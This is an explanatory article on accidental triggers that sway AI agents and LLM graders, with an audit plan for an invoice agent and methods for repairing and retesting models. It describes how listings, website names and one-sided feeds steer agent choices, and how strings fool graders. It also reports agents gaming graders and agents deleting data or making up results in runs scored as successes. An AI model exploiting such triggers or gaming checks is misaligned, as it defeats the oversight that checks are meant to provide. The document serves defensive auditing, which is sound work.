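Agents often choose tools from a public directory where each provider writes its own listing. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small OpenAI models had to choose between pairs of listings that differed in one respect. Adding four kinds of praise, including phrases like "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. When the two listings were identical, the first listing's share of picks was 72 points higher than the second's.

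Praise sometimes outweighed facts too. When a tool's stated limit was too small for the job, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with it. However, praise never made either model choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

The name of a website can have a similar effect. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose products, hotels and academic papers from search results. They then swapped the website names within pairs of equally suitable items, leaving the titles and content unchanged. Every model picked an item more often when it appeared under the name of a website the model preferred. For products, the gap ranged from 19 to 65 points.

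In ordinary searches, some items met one fewer requirement than a rival. When an agent picked exactly one of the two, it chose the worse item about 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred website and the better one came from a disliked website. When the websites were reversed, it chose the worse item about 2% of the time.

Song and colleagues also created such a preference from scratch by training three models on 5,000 product choices in which an invented shop's name appeared with the better product 80% of the time. Given two equally good products, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% when the training choices were balanced. Every training label was correct, so this is a clear example of ordinary training producing an accidental trigger.

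Merely mentioning an option can make a model more likely to choose it. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. They added a review of a wrong product that covered only irrelevant matters such as its packaging. Positive reviews raised the probability of choosing that product by 19 percentage points, and negative reviews raised it by 17. In a separate test on workplace decisions, they moved the added text from the user's message to a tool's response, and four of the five models still shifted in the same direction.

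In shopping experiments by the MIT Media Lab, agents responded far more strongly than humans to the same changes in order, price, rating and persuasive messages. An employee who checks the invoice agent's work may therefore miss the feature that decided a case.

### An audit in seven steps

The seven steps below follow from the evidence on triggers and on agents, but the sequence as a whole is an inference.

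| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. List the costly decisions | Inference |
| 2. List the fields that outsiders can write | Inference, supported by the experiments above |
| 3. Gather candidate features | Published tests of each method, mostly on small models |
| 4. Screen the candidates cheaply | Published evidence on one topic, using documents instead of words |
| 5. Confirm the survivors on fresh cases | Standard statistics and published paired tests |
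| 6. Run the whole system | Indirect evidence from agents that failed for other reasons |
| 7. Rank the findings | Inference |

For the invoice agent, the decisions where a mistake could be costly include approving an invoice, adding a supplier, accepting a supplier's new bank details and ruling that an invoice is not a duplicate. New bank details need special care because one wrong decision redirects every later payment to that supplier. The auditor also notes which error an outsider would want. A dishonest supplier wants its invoices approved, while a competitor might want a rival's invoices rejected.

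Next, the auditor lists what each decision depends on and who can write it:

| Field | Who can write it | Decisions that may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Item descriptions and memo | Any supplier | Approval, duplicate check |
| File names | Any supplier | Approval, duplicate check |
| Covering email | Any supplier, or someone posing as one | New bank details |
| Websites and reviews | Anyone | Adding a supplier |
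| The agent's saved notes | Indirectly, a supplier whose text the agent copies | All later decisions |
| Purchase order | Employees only | Approval |

The auditor can check the list by putting a different harmless string in each field and searching the agent's logs for those strings. If a string from one supplier's memo appears in another supplier's case, the agent probably carried it there in its notes.

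### Gathering candidates

Candidate features can come from three places. The first is data. If the developer fine-tuned the model on the company's past decisions, the auditor can count words to find those that appear mostly on approved invoices. As the work on code models showed, the words most skewed toward one outcome often fail as triggers by themselves, so the auditor should also try them in combination.

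The second source is trigger inversion on a surrogate model, an open model that the auditor searches in place of the closed one. The third is a list of proposals from a language model. The auditor can add to this list features that have swayed other agents, such as praise, list order and a website's name.

An auditor could also have another agent search for triggers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built an investigator agent and tested it on 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. The agent did best with black-box tools, which is encouraging for audits of closed models. But some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, so an auditor should test the investigator and its tools together. The planted behaviours were broad habits, and finding them is a different problem from finding a single odd word that acts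 as a trigger.

### What a surrogate can find

Chen and colleagues tested three ways in which a surrogate might resemble its target, using the code models described earlier:

| What the two models share | How the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Searched two models together and tried the triggers on a third | Triggers carried over, usually with some loss of strength |
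| Design | Searched a model fine-tuned on Python and tried the triggers on a copy fine-tuned on Java | Triggers carried over, but less well than with shared data |
| Knowledge copied from the target | Searched a small imitation of GPT-3.5 and tried the triggers on GPT-3.5 | One trigger worked 12% of the time and two failed |

The only transfer rate they give as a number is 12%, far below the 81% to 96% for the image classifiers that shared most of their training pictures.

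The comparison between the first two rows is not quite fair. The researchers searched two models together only in the test of shared data, and a joint search favours triggers that carry over between models.

The third row is closest to the position of someone auditing a closed model. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write summaries of Java functions, then trained a model with 350 million weights on them, a method called distillation. On new functions, the copy scored 11.9 out of 100 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 12.8 for GPT-3.5.

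They then searched the copy for four triggers. One failed on the copy, so they did not try it on GPT-3.5. The trigger that changed "open" to "close" in summaries worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time. The triggers for changing "close" to "open" and "read" to "write" did not work on GPT-3.5.

The similar scores show that the copy was about as good at the task, but it could still have made different mistakes. It had trained on 52 million Java functions before it trained on GPT-3.5's summaries, so some of its triggers may have come from that earlier training. As with the defect detectors, there is no figure for random names to compare with the 12%.

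One success in four attempts is still useful to an auditor, because testing four candidates on 300 cases each takes only 1,200 runs of the real agent and the candidates that fail do no harm. However, a surrogate search that yields no working trigger is weak evidence that the closed model has none.

Agents sometimes agree closely enough for a surrogate to be a good guide. In Song and colleagues' study, 12 websites appeared especially often in search results. For ten of them, no model preferred a site that another avoided. But in Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two listings, while the other models favoured the first. An auditor should therefore test a feature from a surrogate in both directions.

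### Screening and confirming

Without a list of candidates, the auditor would have to try every token. Testing 100,000 single tokens on 300 invoices each takes 30 million runs. At an assumed 2 cents a run, that costs $600,000 for one decision and one field, without testing any combinations of tokens. Screening avoids most of this cost by dropping weak candidates early.

For example, suppose the auditor takes three invoices that the agent reliably rejects and adds each token to all three. They keep a token if the agent approves at least two. Suppose also that an irrelevant token flips a decision 5% of the time by chance. If the three results are independent, the chance of keeping a token that flips a share $p$ of invoices is

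$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

A trigger that flips 80% of invoices passes this round 90% of the time. An irrelevant token passes 0.7% of the time, so about 725 irrelevant tokens remain.

The auditor then tries the tokens that passed the first round on 20 new invoices and keeps any token that flips at least five. The strong trigger will almost certainly pass, along with only about two irrelevant tokens. The two rounds take about 315,000 runs, roughly 1% of the full search, and cost about $6,300. Running the invoices without a token adds almost nothing to these totals because every token can be compared with the same runs.

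This screen finds strong triggers but misses most weak ones, because a trigger that flips 20% of invoices has only a 10% chance of surviving the first round. It will also miss a trigger that works only on a kind of invoice absent from the first three.

The auditor can save more by replaying only the approval decision with stored inputs. If the agent calls the model a dozen times per invoice, this cuts the cost of each run to about a twelfth. But a replay misses any feature that acts earlier, such as one that leads the agent to open the wrong purchase order.

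The few remaining tokens need a paired test on new invoices, because the best of 100,000 tokens will usually seem to have a stronger effect in the screening than it really has. The auditor might run each of 300 new invoices in three versions: with the token, without it, and with a neutral word in the same place, for a total of 900 runs per token. The test statistics are the same as in the previous section.

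### Combinations that single-feature tests miss

Some influences come from a combination of inputs rather than any one feature. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026) tested whether a biased selection of social media posts can change an agent's decision. In each run, the agent scrolled through posts for ten turns and then chose between options. Only the selection and order of the posts changed, while the model, its assigned personality, the topic and the final question stayed the same.

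The study covered 2,785 runs on four open models from three developers. A one-sided feed could change a decision that a model was unsure about, in the clearest cases raising the share of runs choosing one option from 5% to 100%. The p-value given for the strongest result, 3 in 10 billion, matches a change from 1 run in 20 to all 20. The effect grew as the feeds became more one-sided, and it persisted when a different model wrote the posts. It also appeared in security decisions, such as whether to remove an approval step before new software goes live.

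One-sided feeds could not overturn a decision that a model already favoured or held firmly, and one frontier model kept its default choice.

Each post in such a feed can be harmless on its own, so testing posts one at a time may find nothing. As an invented example, suppose an agent chooses an option 5% of the time, and each one-sided post adds 0.13 to the log-odds of that choice. One post raises the rate to 5.7%, about two extra cases in 300, which a paired test would almost certainly miss. Forty-five such posts raise it to about 95%.

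*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026), a revised version of the same study, separated the effect of which posts were selected from the effect of their order. With topic, length and strength of argument matched, a one-sided selection shifted a susceptible model's decisions, but reordering the same posts did not.

The revised version also provides the best evidence for screening with only a few documents. Usman asked models six questions about office and remote work, each with three possible answers. Each model answered after reading five documents that favoured one side and, separately, after reading five that favoured the other. Usman used the difference between its answers to predict the difference after 45 other documents.

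On the question of company-wide policy, the short test gave a difference of 0.95 for the model Granite 4, and the long test gave 1.00. A difference of 1 is one step, such as from hybrid work to full-time office work. Of the 18 combinations of model and question in the main test, 13 had sizeable effects, and the short test predicted the direction of 12 of those. When used to flag risky combinations, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 13, so a clean result from a short test shouldn't end the audit. The evidence is also limited to six questions on a single topic.

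The 45 documents had no statistically significant effect on three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, though Usman warns that this doesn't prove the versions are robust.

A person who read 45 arguments for one side might also change their mind, so a one-sided feed isn't clearly an accidental trigger. It still matters to an auditor because whoever selects the documents can influence the decision without writing anything false. To test the invoice agent for this, the auditor could replace all the reviews of a new supplier with an equally truthful set that leans the other way, then compare the decisions.

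### Running the whole system

A flipped approval in a replay doesn't necessarily mean money leaves the company, so the auditor needs to run the complete agent on a test copy of the payment system, with and without each confirmed feature, and compare everything it does.

Comparing only the final results can miss changes in an agent's behavior. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared software agents' runs with and without a document of task guidance. The average success rate changed by only 0.3 points, but the runs differed in 522 identifiable ways, such as files that the task did not call for. Rahman and colleagues likewise found runs that scored as successes even though the agent had deleted data or made up a result. For the invoice agent, the auditor should compare the searches it ran, the notes it saved and any changes to supplier records. The auditor should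 also have the agent process several invoices in a row without clearing its notes, because a phrase from the first could affect the fifth.

The software around the model can fail too. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If the invoice system counted an interrupted check as a pass, any text that set off the filter would work as a trigger, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

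The test should also include any checks on the agent's approvals. Suppose a word makes the agent approve 60% of the invoices it should reject, and a second language model checks each approval. If the word also fools the second model 60% of the time, independently of the first, 36% of those invoices get through. But if the word fools both models on the same invoices, 60% still get through. Models trained on similar data often share triggers, so the auditor should directly measure how often a word fools both models.

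Human approvers need testing under normal working conditions, because an employee who sees only the agent's summary may have no reason to doubt it. A supplier who knows about the $5,000 threshold can also stay under it by sending an invoice for $4,900.

### Ranking the findings

The flip rate alone is a poor guide to urgency. Here are four invented findings, with success rates measured on the whole system:

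| Feature | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per attempt | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in an email requesting new bank details | 3% | $50,000 | $1,500 | Someone with access to a supplier's email account |
| Word in the invoice memo | 40% | $3,000 | $1,200 | Any supplier |
| File name that delays an invoice | 70% | $20 | $14 | Any supplier |
| Word in the purchase order | 85% | $3,000 | $2,550 | Employees only |

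The purchase order has the highest success rate and the highest expected loss, but outsiders can't write it, so it belongs in a review of fraud by employees. Of the other three, the bank details have the highest expected loss, but an attacker first needs access to a supplier's email. The company could reasonably fix the memo field first because any supplier can use it at no cost.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each false invoice has a 40% chance of success and the results are independent, a supplier who can send three different ones has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting resubmissions would reduce that risk even before anyone repairs the model.

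## Repairing a trigger and testing the repair

Researchers designed most published backdoor removal methods for planted triggers. These methods look for something abnormal, such as neurons that stay quiet until the trigger appears. An accidental trigger works through features that the model also uses on ordinary inputs, so there may be nothing abnormal to find, and removing those features would worsen the model's normal performance.

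### Why the usual defences fail

Tao and colleagues tested several of these defences on clean image models with accidental triggers. One of them, STRIP, filters inputs as they arrive by blending each picture with many clean ones and measuring how much the model's predictions vary. A planted trigger tends to produce the same prediction in every blend, so STRIP rejects pictures whose predictions vary unusually little.

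When set to reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP caught more than 80% of the pictures with a universal patch on only 4 of 20 ImageNet models. It did that well on one model for label-specific patches, and on none for changes to colour and texture. Tao and colleagues think STRIP's blending mixes the trigger with similar features in the clean pictures, making the two hard to tell apart.

PatchCleanser is meant to guarantee a correct answer. It covers one part of the picture after another with a black mask, repeats this with a second mask, and checks whether the model's answers are the same. The masks have to be big enough to hide the trigger but small enough to leave the object recognisable. It could guarantee the right answer for only 0.20% of pictures with an accidental patch and for none with three other kinds of trigger. Tao and colleagues attribute these failures to triggers that spread over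 a large area. That explains the results for the other three kinds better than the result for the patch, unless the patch's pixels were scattered.

Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because planted backdoors often use such neurons, and then briefly retrains the model. When Tao and colleagues searched the pruned models for triggers again, they found patch triggers that worked as well as before and colour and texture triggers that were only slightly weaker.

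### Hardening and adversarial training

Hardening retrains a model on its own triggers. The developer searches the current model for a trigger, adds it to training pictures without changing their correct labels, trains on them, and searches again as the model changes. Tao and colleagues hardened one CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways. All the figures are percentages, and those after the accuracy column are attack success rates:

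| Model | Accuracy | Fixed patch | Varying patch | Half of another picture | Photo filter | Sunrise-like style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 95.0 | 75.4 | 100 | 47.6 | 89.9 |
| Hardened on patches | 91.0 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 100 | 35.9 | 73.3 |
| Hardened on colour and texture | 92.0 | 82.1 | 52.9 | 100 | 0.0 | 35.8 |

Hardening on fixed patches also protected the model against varying ones, but protected it much less against changes in style. A developer would therefore have to harden against each class of trigger. Neither version of the hardening helped against the half-picture trigger, but this is the least worrying failure because that trigger arguably fails the human condition.

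Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.1% to 91.0%, which means 29% more errors. Tao and colleagues describe this loss as minor, but a deployer who rarely faces attackers might not think the repair is worth it.

Adversarial training is an older method that sounds similar. In simplified form, the two methods minimise

$$\text{adversarial training:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

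$$\text{hardening:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big]+\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)),\,y)\big]$$

Adversarial training finds a separate change $\delta$ for every picture and limits its size to $\epsilon$. Hardening finds one trigger $g$ that works on many pictures, which is closer to how an attacker would exploit an accidental trigger.

Tao and colleagues searched for triggers in five ImageNet models that other researchers had adversarially trained with different values of $\epsilon$. At small values, patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time. At $\epsilon=5$, a working patch had to be larger than their size limit, but the model's accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normal model. The success rate of colour and texture triggers fell to 20% at $\epsilon=1$, where accuracy was about 5 points below the normal model's. It was 60% at $\epsilon=3$, so stronger adversarial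 training is not reliably safer.

### Unlearning a known trigger

Unlearning starts from triggers that a search has already found. The developer makes a small set of examples that contain the trigger but contradict its effect, then fine-tunes the model on them. Chen and colleagues compared this with four other defences on their code models. These are the attack success rates for defect detection:

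| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation Clustering (filters training data) | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode (filters training data) | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE (changes the training method) | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify (cleans inputs) | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Unlearning was the only method that worked consistently across tasks, and some of the others made the triggers stronger. Unlearning hardly changed accuracy on defect detection, but in code search it lowered the score for ranking the right answer near the top by 2.5 to 4.6 points, more than any other defence did.

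The test also favors unlearning, because Chen and colleagues measured success with the same triggers they had trained the model to ignore. They acknowledge that triggers the search missed could work almost as well as before. ScanNBT, their broader search tool, found many different triggers in CodeBERT, so running it on the repaired model would have been a useful test.

Unlearning can also overshoot. In the naive Bayes example, one word occurs in 38 negative reviews and 2 positive ones. Adding 36 positive reviews that contain the word would reduce its weight towards "negative" from 2.9 to zero. Adding 200 would give it a weight of about 1.7 towards "positive", and an attacker could then use the word to push reviews towards that label.

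### Repairing the graders

Some graders accepted empty answers, a fault discovered in a failed training run. Their repair shows how good a fix can look on known triggers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from a grader's training set, had another model write worked solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these fragments as wrong answers and added them to the original 160,000 training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten near-empty answers used for testing.

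The retrained grader with 7 billion weights accepted those ten answers 0.1% of the time on average, and it agreed with human graders about as often as a version trained without the fragments. Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training as a grader, which lowered the rate from 12.6% in the general-purpose model that both started from to 1.1% in the version trained without the fragments. Adding the fragments made more difference in the worst case, where it lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

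Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, then looked for new strings. They built candidates from words that a grader predicts are likely to come next in an answer, and kept those that changed its verdict from "no" to "yes". On Zhao and colleagues' retrained grader, the ten old answers almost never succeeded, while the new strings succeeded on 2% to 10% of questions. A question counted as a success if any string in a large pool worked, so a single string would succeed less often.

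Li, Wu and Liu also retrained graders themselves. Omni-Judge, a grader for mathematics, gave the clearest warning:

| Retraining | Strings used in training accepted | New strings accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| Known strings, sampled as found | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Known strings, balanced across nine types | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |

Testing only the strings used in training would have made the first repair look perfect, although it did nothing against new ones. Most of the training strings were of two or three types, and the grader learned little about the rest. Adding more examples didn't solve this. Training on 10 strings chosen to cover all nine types left a rate of 4.0% on new strings, while training on 50 strings, mostly of two types, left 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may have affected the results.

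### Cleaning the training data

A developer could try to remove spurious words before training by having a language model paraphrase the training data. Mateos Salles (2026) tested this in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* by inserting words into the texts of one class, as in the earlier LoRA experiments. Paraphrasing removed most of the inserted dates and web-page tags but kept many names, because the model worked them into the sentence. For example, a negative review with the stray word "Aquamarine" became a complaint about a film called *Aquamarine*. Grammar-correction tools did worse, leaving roughly 70% to 95% of the inserted words in place.

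Adding the words at test time made the model mislabel 50.1% of texts without paraphrasing and 18.8% after paraphrasing. The same kind of model mislabels about 20% of film reviews anyway, so the remaining effect may be small. But when at least 75% of the inserted words survived paraphrasing, adding the opposite class's word flipped 62% to 85% of predictions.

Planted triggers can survive rewriting too. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports success rates above 99% after a model rewrote the tampered examples and a filter screened them. One of the triggers was the topic of AI, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. "Tomatoes" would probably survive for the same reason, so balancing the labels of reviews that mention tomatoes seems more promising than rewording them.

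### Repairs outside the model

Retraining takes time, and a deployer who rents a closed model can't do it at all. They can still change what reaches the model and what happens to its decision.

The simplest change is to withhold a field that the model doesn't need. For example, the invoice agent could receive "attachment 1" instead of a file name chosen by the supplier. Hiding the question from a grader is the same kind of repair. It worked well for school arithmetic, but some answers can't be graded without the question. Similarly, the invoice agent needs the item descriptions, so they can't be withheld.

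Normalising the input means putting it into a standard form, for example by removing unusual characters and extra spaces. Whether this helps depends on the trigger. Li, Wu and Liu found that excluding strings with formatting markers and a few suspicious words cut Omni-Judge's false positives from 30.4% to 1.4%. For another grader, Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it. The word "Okay" followed by a comma worked on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the set.

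Blocking known triggers is an even weaker repair. Zhao and colleagues found that "mental process", a near-synonym of one of their original phrases, fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of school arithmetic questions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on graders, concludes from Zhao and colleagues' search of 1.5 million sentences that blocklists can't solve the problem, since an attacker can keep generating new phrases.

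A second check can help if it depends on different evidence. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to fool a grader by filling its messages with increasingly complex code. A separate check on the style of the messages stopped this. Asking the same model several times is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step and vote over five attempts, its false-positive rate on school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

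The company should confirm changes such as new bank details through a source the sender doesn't control, like a phone number already on file. The employee who approves the change needs to see the original request and the result of that check. If the problem is a one-sided selection of documents, the company should balance the selection, because blocking any one document would achieve little.

### The retest

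A retest should cover at least four things:

1. Run the old trigger on new cases, and check that it doesn't now push decisions the other way.
2. Try variants, such as synonyms, fragments, different spellings and other positions in the input.
3. Search the repaired system again from scratch, with at least as much effort as the first search.
4. Measure ordinary accuracy, including on legitimate inputs that contain the feature.

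The fresh search matters most because a model can have many triggers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar problem in the programs that check agents' work. Its audit found ways to cheat in 409 of 1,860 tasks, often several in the same task, so blocking one could leave others open. Yet developers often test repairs narrowly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether adversarial training protects language models against attacks other than the one it targets.

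A repair can leave triggers in place but make them harder to find by searching the repaired model, so the auditor should also test triggers found on other models. When Li, Wu and Liu searched the repaired Omni-Judge with their own method, none of the 50 candidates worked. But when they searched two other models and tried the resulting 3,954 strings on Omni-Judge, the false-positive rate was 12.3%.

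They also tested a repaired grader under the conditions that had exposed the fault, by using it to train another model. With the original Qwen3-30B as grader, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics produced at least 200 false positives each. With the repaired version, none of the 10 runs did, and the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42.

The accuracy check needs more cases than the trigger check. Suppose a repair changes 4% of all decisions from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. A paired test needs about 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this net loss of 2 points. The auditor should also look at each kind of error separately. One version of Omni-Judge, retrained on five strings, accepted only 1.3% of new trigger strings but rejected 16.5% of correct answers.

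### Whom to tell and how much to publish

The deployer should hear about the trigger first, because they can withhold an input field from the model or add an approval step the same day. The developer needs the exact trigger, the success rate, the model version and enough test cases to reproduce the result. A coordination centre such as CERT/CC can help reach the developers of other models that may share the trigger. People who received a wrong decision may also deserve a review of their case.

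Deciding whether to publish is harder for an accidental trigger than for many software flaws. Anyone who reads about the trigger can use it by typing a word, and a developer who has released a model's weights can't repair copies people have already downloaded. But users can't protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about, and programmers may set off a trigger like "filename" by accident.

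Zhao and colleagues printed their ten answers in full, arguing that developers need to know about such flaws to fix them, and promised to release the repaired graders and their training data. Li, Wu and Liu published their method and some examples, but plan to release the full set of strings only to people who register. For a system still in use, a reasonable compromise is to publish the kind of feature, its success rate and the test method immediately, but hold back the exact trigger until the deployer has a working repair. Even then, the auditor should keep some triggers private, because if developers train on every known trigger, the auditor will have none left to test whether the next repair works on triggers outside the training data.

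### Legal duties

Neither the EU AI Act nor the new Illinois law on frontier AI appears to require a search for accidental triggers. Article 15 of the EU Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The text, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires measures against adversarial examples and "model flaws" where appropriate. That wording seems to cover accidental triggers, but it doesn't specify a test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guidance lists recorded robustness tests as evidence of compliance, so a report of a trigger search and retest could be useful evidence. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*,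 Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the standards and measurement methods that will fill in the details. In Illinois, large frontier developers will need an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that builds an invoice agent on someone else's model would not have to commission one, because the duty falls on the model's developer.
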